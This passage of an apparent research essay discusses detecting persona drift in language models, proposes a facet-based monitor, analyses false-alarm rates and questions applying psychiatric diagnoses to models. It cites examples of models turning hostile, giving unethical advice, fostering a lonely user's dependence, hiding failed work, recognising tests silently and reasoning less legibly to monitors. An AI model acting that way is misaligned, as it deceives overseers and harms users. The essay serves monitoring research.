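People who use a closed model through its developer's service can't see its activations. They can still ask it the same questions before and during a conversation and compare the answers. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding *E*, and calculate

drift = 1 − cos(E(first answer), E(later answer))

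Like the Assistant Axis, this measures only how far an answer has moved, so an answer that has become more cruel could get the same score as one that has become more apologetic.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on coding agents. They copied a real session at up to 12 points, asked each copy unrelated questions and then threw it away, so the questions couldn't affect the session itself. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

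For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. One model that normally claimed to have no preferences now said it preferred Python. The change often appeared early and didn't keep growing, and a short reminder of the intended behaviour usually reversed it. The result is limited as evidence about harmful personas because agreement between judges was only moderate (κ = 0.42) and preferring a programming language doesn't obviously make a chatbot worse.

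Nautilus Compass, the system that Wang built, looks for particular bad habits in coding sessions. It compares the user's latest prompt with example sentences, called anchors, that describe good practice or known mistakes. One of the mistakes is assuming that a deployment succeeded without checking. The score is

D = s⁺ − s⁻

where s⁺ is the average similarity to the three closest good anchors and s⁻ the average similarity to the three closest bad ones. A score below −0.032 triggers an alert, which the system adds to the model's instructions.

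Wang reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on held-out prompts from real sessions, but according to the evaluation section, those results are still to come. A higher figure of 0.92 comes from 100 invented prompts, and Wang had already used the system's mistakes on those prompts to improve the anchors.

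A more basic problem is that Nautilus Compass scores only the user's messages, not the model's replies. This is partly justified by the Assistant Axis results, in which user messages strongly predicted the model's position on the axis. But if a model became hostile in response to ordinary requests, as Sydney did when asked about cinema times, Nautilus Compass would probably miss it.

The alerts also did little to change behaviour. Across six models, the average safety score rose from 0.830 to 0.840, which is well within what chance could produce. Of the four kinds of behaviour tested, only resistance to inventing past agreements changed significantly, rising from 0.800 to 0.871, and that result would not remain significant after correcting for the four tests.

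### What a clinical profile could add

A profile would help most in deciding what to do about drift. Lu and colleagues describe three conversations in which Qwen drifted far from its default persona. The facets and responses below are suggestions, not part of their study.

| What Qwen did | Possible facets | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Gave unethical advice after a user told it to play an insider-trading broker | Deceitfulness, perhaps callousness | Refuse, and check the account for misuse |
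| Told a user with worried relatives that they were a "pioneer" of a new kind of mind | Unusual beliefs, submissiveness | Restore the default persona and stop endorsing the theory |
| Promised an isolated user "I will be with you forever" | Submissiveness, very low intimacy avoidance | Encourage contact with other people and check for suicidal thoughts |

The first is an induced persona and the other two are drift. All three would look alike on the Assistant Axis, although their causes and remedies differ. A monitor should also flag unusually low scores as well as high ones, because too little distance from a lonely user can be harmful, as in the third case.

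Clinical definitions would also give raters something more specific to look for than a "harmful persona". For example, the facet descriptions separate callousness from hostility, so raters who dislike a reply have to decide whether it shows indifference or anger. Raters would still need the concrete, observable items proposed earlier for observer ratings.

ICD-11's separation of severity from style may be the most useful idea to borrow. A severity scale for models could rate a change 0 if it affects only the tone, 2 if it interferes with the user's task, and 4 if it causes serious harm or the model resists correction. The agent that preferred Python would score 0 however far it had drifted, while a pleasant, patient model that encouraged a suicidal user would score 4.

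Different raters should judge severity and traits, because an unpleasant persona may seem more harmful than it is.

### A proposed monitor

The following design combines these ideas. It is a proposal and nobody has tested it.

1. **Write the rubric.** The developer picks perhaps ten facets that matter for the product and describes what each looks like in a reply, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The descriptions should be specific. When Wang rewrote abstract principles as sentences about particular actions, the detector's AUC on the invented prompts rose from 0.51 to 0.79. The rubric also needs items for failures that the traits miss, such as invented facts.

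2. **Measure the default persona.** Raters score several hundred ordinary conversations of each kind, which gives an average μ and a standard deviation σ for every facet. Therapy-like conversations need their own baseline, or the monitor will flag most of them.

3. **Screen everything cheaply.** Persona vectors can do this where the developer has access to the activations. Individual neurons are another option, since Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that they usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search without any extra training, though usually not as well as trained classifiers.

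4. **Rate the suspicious conversations.** AI raters score each reply on the rubric, and separate raters score severity. They also receive a random sample of conversations that passed the screen, without knowing which these are, because otherwise the developer would never learn what the screen misses.

5. **Add up the evidence.** The monitor converts each rating x into z = (x − μ) / σ and keeps a running total for each facet:

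   Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

6. **Raise an alarm.** This happens when a total reaches 4 and severity is at least 2. A single reply with a severity of 4 also triggers one. A person then reads the conversation and chooses the response.

The running total reflects the clinical rule that a trait is a pattern. Starting from zero, one reply with z = 3 raises the total to 2.5, and five average replies then bring it back to zero. Four consecutive replies with z = 1.5 raise it from zero to 4. The monitor should cap z at 3, because an assistant's usual callousness is so close to zero that one mildly cold reply could otherwise produce a very large value. A second total using −z would detect unusually low scores.

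The values 0.5, 3 and 4 are only starting points. The developer should adjust them on conversations not used to build the monitor, taking into account how many alarms its staff can read.

### Would it beat a single score?

If a developer only needs to know that something is wrong, ten facets may add nothing to a single score, since OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature was enough to tell the misaligned models from the aligned ones. However, a single misalignment score predicted deception poorly in the fine-tuned models that Domingues and colleagues compared, which is the best reason to expect the facets to help.

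A profile also has more chances to be wrong. Suppose each of 25 facets gives a false alarm in 1% of normal conversations. If the errors are independent, the share of normal conversations with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

Overlapping facets would produce fewer false alarms, but still more than a single score with the same 1% error rate. To compare the two monitors fairly, researchers therefore have to set both to raise the same total number of false alarms, then count how many drifting conversations each catches.

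Both monitors should be tested on the same conversations, with the same raters and computing budget. The test set should include models that drifted in long conversations, models that changed after fine-tuning on flawed data, and models told to play villains. It should also include harmless changes of style, such as a model playing an angel or saying it likes Python, because otherwise a monitor that only detects unusual behavior would score well.

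The profile would be worth the extra effort if it caught more drift than the single score at the same false-alarm rate, particularly kinds of drift that its designers had not used for tuning. It could also be worthwhile if it helped people respond to drift. To test this, researchers could give reviewers either the profile or the single score with each flagged conversation, then compare how often and how quickly they identified the cause. If the profile improved neither detection nor the reviewers' performance, the developer should keep the single score.

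### Rare drift and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time when drift is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 drifts, and the detector catches 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity). Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 drift and the detector catches 90. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

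90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

Reviewers would read about 12 flagged conversations for each real case. For half the flagged conversations to be real cases, specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody has published a good estimate for real users. The calculation also overstates how well current detectors perform. If the scores for good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.83 and 99% specificity catches only about 16% of the bad cases. At the same rate of drift, fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be correct.

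A second detector helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Applying one with the same accuracy to the 1,089 flagged conversations would leave about 81 real cases and 10 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be right. But the gain could mostly disappear if both detectors wrongly flag the same kinds of conversation, such as a novelist asking for a villain's dialogue. If the second detector removed only half the false alarms, 14% of the remaining alarms would be right. This is a reason to combine activations with ratings of the text, instead of using two similar models to rate the same transcript.

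Because drift is rare, testing a detector also requires many conversations. A detector that raises no false alarms in 300 normal conversations could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 normal conversations without a false alarm. Finding 100 cases of natural drift by random sampling would take about 100,000 conversations, so researchers will probably have to use induced personas for much of the testing.

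### Monitoring at the end of 2026

Transcripts may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A trait rater who sees only the text would have less evidence, which strengthens the case for examining activations as well.

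The natural language autoencoder, one of Anthropic's tools for translating activations into ordinary language, consists of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Finding such cases would be valuable when screening for dark traits, because models can give healthier answers when they recognise a test.

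Raters could apply a facet rubric to these descriptions as well as to the replies, which might reveal a callous motive behind a polite answer. However, training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being true, so a plausible account of a model's motives could still be wrong.

Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, similarly says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand well how effective they are. A trait monitor built on such techniques would inherit their errors, so for now it would be safer to use one to choose conversations for people to read than to let it block or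 approve a model by itself.

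## Where does the comparison with human patients fail?

Clinical traits can describe how a persona behaves without implying that anyone is ill. A diagnosis of personality disorder goes much further, because it means that an identifiable patient has had, since youth, a lasting and pervasive pattern that damages their life or causes distress. Language models meet some of these conditions trivially and others not at all, and which ones they meet depends largely on what counts as the patient.

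### Who would the patient be?

Suppose a chatbot becomes callous during one long conversation while thousands of other people use the same model without trouble. The equivalent of the patient might be the model's weights, its default persona, the callous persona or that single conversation.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares similar candidates as possible minds, without settling whether language models have minds. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company may process successive messages of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip handles many conversations at once. The weights are not much better because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts.

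A conversation has more unity. As a model writes each word, it draws on the earlier words and on the internal states it computed for them. When someone asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, and that representation guided what it wrote. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the links between steps are still far too weak to sustain a lasting character, and that the one we seem to see in a conversation is an illusion.

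Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously as candidates, but they use the word more narrowly, for a stable character that researchers can recognise again. This covers the default persona and the malicious persona of emergent misalignment, but may not cover a villain that a model plays once for a user. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary.

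A persona that recurs across conversations is the best fit for a diagnosis, because a disorder has to last longer than one encounter. But unlike a human patient, it could be present in thousands of unconnected conversations at once, and therapy that improved it in one would not change it in the others.

### A lasting pattern across situations

The AMPD requires a relatively stable pattern, and Clark notes that ICD-11 gives two years as an example of long enough. A model can meet this requirement even if nobody uses it, because its weights don't change between conversations. A developer could store a model for two years and get the same answers at the end as at the start. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that setting the temperature to 0 makes answers almost perfectly repeatable.

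A person who is still suspicious after two years has stayed that way through new colleagues, arguments and perhaps a change of job. A model that has been stored for two years has not been exposed to anything that could change it. A closer equivalent would be a persona that persists through long conversations, different users and further training.

| Possible patient | How long it lasts | Is its conduct consistent across situations? |
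|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until the developer changes or withdraws them | No, because they can produce many personas |
| The default persona | Until the developer changes the weights or standing instructions | Mostly, but it drifts in some emotional and philosophical conversations |
| A prompted persona | Until someone removes the instruction | It depends on the instruction |
| A fine-tuned persona | Until further training removes it | Sometimes, but some appear only after a trigger word |
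| One conversation | Until the user stops | Hard to tell, because it involves one user and few situations |

Prompted personas can be very repeatable. In *Stable Personas* (2026), differences between conversations with an identical set-up accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores, whether the persona rated itself or an observer did. That share looks small because the personas were designed to range from low intensity upwards. A patient's character also persists without instructions, whereas each conversation in the study began with the persona prompt, so the result shows only that the same instruction reliably produces the same character.

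The pattern must also be pervasive. *Personality disorder* reproduces the ICD-11 rule that the disturbance must not be limited to particular relationships or social roles. Grok's "MechaHitler" persona would probably not meet this requirement, nor would one that appears only after a trigger word. In this respect, the clinical definition is too strict for AI. A safety team should care about both personas, because even one that appears once in a million conversations can do serious damage.

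### Impairment, by whose standard?

Criterion A covers identity, self-direction, empathy and intimacy. Raters could judge some of this from a model's replies, such as whether it recognises that a user is upset. Other parts give absurd results. By the human standard for intimacy, an assistant without memory would be severely impaired because it can't maintain a friendship, though most developers don't want it to seek one. A chatbot that begged users to stay might be rated healthier because it appears to want closeness.

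Identity is also hard to compare between people and models. A person should have a stable sense of who they are, but it isn't obvious what a model's "I" should refer to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to identify with their weights, the current instance, their whole model family, a goal or a preference. If a few training examples can change what a model identifies with, its answer to that question is weak evidence about whether it has a healthy identity.

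Ordinary models also make claims that would worry a psychiatrist if a patient made them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a Claude model that was running a vending-machine business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, attribute such claims to the many human characters in the model's training text. A rater who scored the claim as a sign of disturbed identity would be mistaking a side effect of training on human writing for pathology.

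Even in people, Criterion A is a poor guide to the traits that matter most for AI safety. Thimm found that overall impairment correlated at 0.68 with depressivity and 0.64 with suspiciousness, but at only 0.42 with deceitfulness, 0.31 with grandiosity and 0.26 with manipulativeness. Impairment and manipulativeness therefore share only about 7% of their variance. Each estimate rests on just six to eight samples, but together they suggest that a measure of impairment would detect a depressive persona much more readily than a manipulative one.

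The idea of impairment rests on a harder one, dysfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) gives two influential definitions. Jerome Wakefield defines a disorder as a harmful failure of some internal mechanism to do what it evolved to do. Christopher Boorse defines a disease as a condition that lowers some ability below what is typical for the species, given a person's age and sex.

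Neither definition transfers well to language models. Language models did not get functions from natural selection, so their purpose has to come from people, who may want different things. A model that a fraudster has fine-tuned to deceive pensioners does what the fraudster wants. A model fine-tuned on insecure code has learned what it was trained on, and is broken only by the standards of someone who wanted a safe assistant.

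Boorse's definition requires a comparison group, and critics already call the choice of group arbitrary for people. For models, the definition could also count a widespread fault as healthy because it is typical. Flattery would qualify if most chatbots flattered their users. It is clearer to state which standard the agent violates, for example "the agent hides errors that its developer requires it to report", than to call the agent dysfunctional.

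### Distress and development

The comparison with human patients doesn't fail merely because a model may feel nothing, since distress is not necessary for a diagnosis. ICD-11 requires "substantial distress or significant impairment", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives narcissistic personality disorder as an example of a disorder without apparent suffering.

A model's complaints can't establish that it is in distress. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning got worse when it did. They think models write this way because they predict how a human in the assistant's position would react. Whether AI systems have conscious experiences is a separate question, and the researchers are highly uncertain about it. Training a model to deny having emotions wouldn't settle that question, and they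 warn that it might teach the persona to conceal things.

The developmental condition fails more clearly. In people, the disturbance usually appears in childhood, grows during adolescence and continues into adulthood. A model's first training on human text is a poor match for childhood, because there is no typical age at which models become callous and no normal adolescence to compare them with. Dark personas also don't have to develop gradually, since Lulla and colleagues produced them by fine-tuning on a few dozen questionnaire answers.

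Clinicians also don't diagnose a personality disorder when a drug or the person's social setting better explains the pattern. Activation steering resembles a drug more than a temperament, because its effect comes from outside the model and normally ends when the steering does. A model that plays a villain on request is responding to its setting. Applying these exclusions consistently would rule out most of the induced personas that researchers have studied.

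### Do models have a personality to be disordered?

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They reviewed studies of models' answers to Big Five questionnaires and compared the findings with six characteristics that psychologists use to define personality. They concluded that models do not fully meet any of them.

| Characteristic | Verdict of Zierahn and colleagues |
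|---|---|
| Traits are internal factors | Mixed evidence: some answers form coherent patterns, but they may only reproduce the training text |
| Stable over time | Too little evidence, and what exists is inconclusive |
| Consistent across situations | Minimal evidence: scores change with the prompt, an assigned character or the conversation partner |
| Differ between individuals | Limited support: most models share a socially desirable profile |
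| Influence behaviour | Mixed evidence: trait prompts change behaviour, but self-reports often fail to predict it |
| Summarise behaviour usefully | No, in theory or in practice |

Some of these verdicts are better supported than others. The lack of evidence for stability over time does not establish instability. The shared profile mostly describes default personas, and a model fine-tuned to be Machiavellian clearly differs from the original.

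The last verdict is the most sweeping and has the weakest argument behind it. Zierahn and colleagues point out that statements such as "I am the life of the party" make no sense for a chatbot. That is a good reason to replace the statements, but "deceitful" could still describe an agent that keeps reporting failed work as finished. They accept that personality tests might supply a standard vocabulary for how models deal with people, provided researchers test whether it works. They also reviewed no clinical scales, so applying their conclusion to the PID-5 depends on its resemblance to the Big Five.

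### Why human norms and cut-offs don't transfer

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a human test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died.

Their argument starts from a standard equation for a respondent's answer to statement *i*:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

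Here ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on it, αᵢ is the answer expected when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is noise. Psychologists estimate α and λ from people's answers. For a test to work equally well in another group, respondents with the same trait level must have the same distribution of answers in both groups:

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

A cut-off set for people has the same meaning for AI models only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which means that the same trait level gives the same expected score in both groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that callousness scores on the PID-5's scale of 0 to 3 equal α + λ × trait level, with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.8 for people. A cut-off of 1.8 then picks out people with a trait level above 2. If a model has α = 0.6 and λ = 0.3, even the maximum trait level of 3 gives a score of only 1.5, so the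 cut-off would miss the most callous model possible.

Percentiles are also hard to apply to AI models. NovoPsych's cut-offs come from a sample of American adults, and no comparable population of models exists. If researchers counted each model once, the percentiles would change with every release. If they counted each conversation instead, the norm would depend largely on the most popular chatbot.

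A model that always picks the middle option can score fairly close to the human average. In one reference sample, people's Big Five averages were between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to make predictions that could clearly fail, and a prediction that a model will score near the human mean is too easy to meet.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects measurement invariance as a test of how well models simulate people, because invariance is so sensitive to culture that it is hard to achieve even between human groups. That may be a fair defence of simulation research, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use clinical cut-offs, since norms that transfer poorly between cultures are unlikely to suit software.

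### Are extreme traits a disorder even in people?

Psychologists disagree about whether extreme traits amount to a disorder, which further weakens the inference from a model's trait scores to a disorder. Zavlis argues in *Personality disorder is not about personality traits* that extreme traits occur in every kind of mental disorder. Neuroticism has an average effect size of d = 1.71 for disorders such as depression and anxiety, but only 0.56 for personality disorders. The averages for disinhibition are 1.09 for substance use and 0.22 for personality disorders. If extreme traits were enough for a diagnosis, either all mental disorders would be personality disorders or none would.

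The comparison is a little uneven, because an average across personality disorders mixes people with very different profiles, such as avoidant and antisocial. But it does show that a high score alone can't identify a personality disorder. Zavlis would call many of these conditions "relational disorders", because the domains most closely tied to them, antagonism and detachment, concern how people treat one another.

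Other psychologists would drop Criterion A instead. García and colleagues, quoted in Aftab's *Either all psychopathology is personality psychopathology or there is no such thing*, argue that it adds nothing beyond the traits. They would keep Criterion B and assess how the traits affect a person's life. Aftab thinks this would leave nothing distinctive about personality disorder, but concedes that measures of Criterion A often pick up general distress.

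Thimm's meta-analysis can't settle the dispute, because several explanations fit the overlap. Both criteria may reflect a general dysfunction. Most of the studies also measured both by self-report, which may have inflated the overlap. Some questionnaire items for the two criteria are nearly the same, since identity and depressivity both involve self-esteem. One criterion may also cause the other. For example, poor empathy might make a person callous, or withdrawal might damage the capacity for intimacy.

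García and colleagues' proposal would be easier to adapt for AI because a developer can rate a persona's traits and the harm it does without deciding whether the model has a self. But calling the result a diagnosis would still require a patient, a lasting pattern and suitable norms.

Zavlis's emphasis on relationships is also useful, because some AI failures depend on the user as much as on the model. Zavlis also argues that no trait is good or bad in every context. Suspicion, for example, might make an agent very good at checking invoices but very bad at comforting someone.

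### Traits as summaries of conduct

A defender of the clinical traits can accept most of these objections and still use the traits to describe behavior. "Callous" could mean that a persona regularly dismisses harm to other people, without implying anything about what the persona feels, just as "brittle" describes how glass tends to break when dropped.

Observers do seem able to agree on such summaries. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 151 people and three AI judges rated models' open-ended answers. Their average ratings of the models correlated at 0.51, and at 0.63 for guardedness (how cautious a model is). The models' own questionnaire answers correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it nearly two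 standard deviations above average.

Agreement was weaker for deference, at 0.25, which could be chance with 25 models. None of the five traits was as dark as deceit or callousness, so clinical facets would need their own test. Also, if "callous" only summarizes the replies a persona has given, it can't explain why the persona gave them. The word helps predict conduct only if the conduct recurs in situations the raters haven't seen.

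### Human patterns in human text

Another defence is that personas learned from human writing may preserve the way traits go together in people. Marks and colleagues apply to training in general the idea that OpenAI's researchers used to explain emergent misalignment: each new example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Their argument is informal, but Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

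P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

Here *c* is a character, *x* a request and *y* the answer. Suppose the training examples contain code with security flaws that the assistant doesn't mention. The probabilities below are invented.

| Character | Initial probability | Chance of writing such code | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 20% | Under 0.1% |
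| Careless | 8% | 30% | 53% | 33% |
| Malicious | 2% | 60% | 27% | 67% |

One flawed answer mainly suggests carelessness, which is close to disinhibition, but several make malice more likely, along with the other traits human writers associate with malicious people. If the user had asked for insecure code, even a careful character would have written it, so the examples would be weak evidence about the character. This fits the finding that models trained on insecure code that users had requested did not become broadly misaligned.

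If Marks and colleagues are right, developers can use clinical research to decide which traits to test for next. A developer who finds deceit in a persona should also test for manipulativeness and callousness, because these traits tend to accompany deceit in people.

However, they don't test whether human trait correlations also hold in models, which are trained on text about fictional villains as well as real people. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Haase and colleagues' simulated patients likewise resembled a stereotype of eating disorders more than the actual cases. A dark persona may therefore combine traits the way stereotyped fictional characters do, rather than the way real patients do.

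The structure may also differ between models. Beckmann and Butlin note that in the Assistant Axis study, four dimensions captured 70% of the variation among 275 roles in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These dimensions describe roles rather than clinical traits, but they are no reason to expect the same five domains in every model.

### Description without diagnosis

The traits remain useful for describing conduct and designing tests. A developer can report that an agent hid a failure in 12 of 40 situations and call this deceitful without claiming that it has a disorder. The developer can also check a test suite against the list of facets to find gaps, for example if it has many tests for hostility but none for irresponsibility.

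Diagnosis fails for models because there is no agreement on what the patient would be, and models have no developmental history or suitable norms. Prognosis also fails, because the course of a disorder over decades in people can't be used to estimate how long a persona will last. A new conversation may end one persona, while another may persist through further training. OpenAI's researchers almost eliminated one model's misalignment with a little retraining, and no human disorder has a comparable course.

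Treating a model like a human patient is risky, because a model that becomes calmer after a therapist's questions may be playing a patient who improves. Engineers can also delete the conversation or restore an earlier version of the weights, which no therapist can do. Human analogies can still suggest experiments. For example, Marks and colleagues compare requesting bad code during training with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. But the evidence for this method comes from results in models.

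### The cost to people with these diagnoses

Words such as "borderline" and "narcissistic" appear in people's medical records as well as in research on AI. *The illusion of personality*, a preprint by Zavlis, calls personality disorder "incredibly stigmatized" and suggests "relational disorder" as a perhaps more humane name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychiatrists have often renamed conditions because of stigma alone. If AI researchers label dangerous machines with these diagnoses, they may strengthen the belief that people who have the diagnoses are dangerous.

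Under the clinical models, a person can have a personality disorder without harming others. They may avoid people, depend on them too much or have no stable sense of who they are. According to *The new ICD-11 diagnosis of personality disorder in forensic psychiatry*, severity also covers poor functioning and harm to oneself, so even a severe disorder need not endanger anyone else.

Loose use of clinical language could cause practical problems in monitoring. Ravenda and colleagues built their steering vectors from the posts of Reddit users who had disclosed a diagnosis. If a developer used the borderline vector as an alarm for harmful personas, they would be treating resemblance to those users' writing as a sign of danger. The alarm might also flag a chatbot helping someone write about their own illness, or playing a patient so a student therapist could practise. With an alarm for specific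 conduct, such as threatening a user or lying about a failed task, the developer would avoid these problems and learn more about what went wrong.
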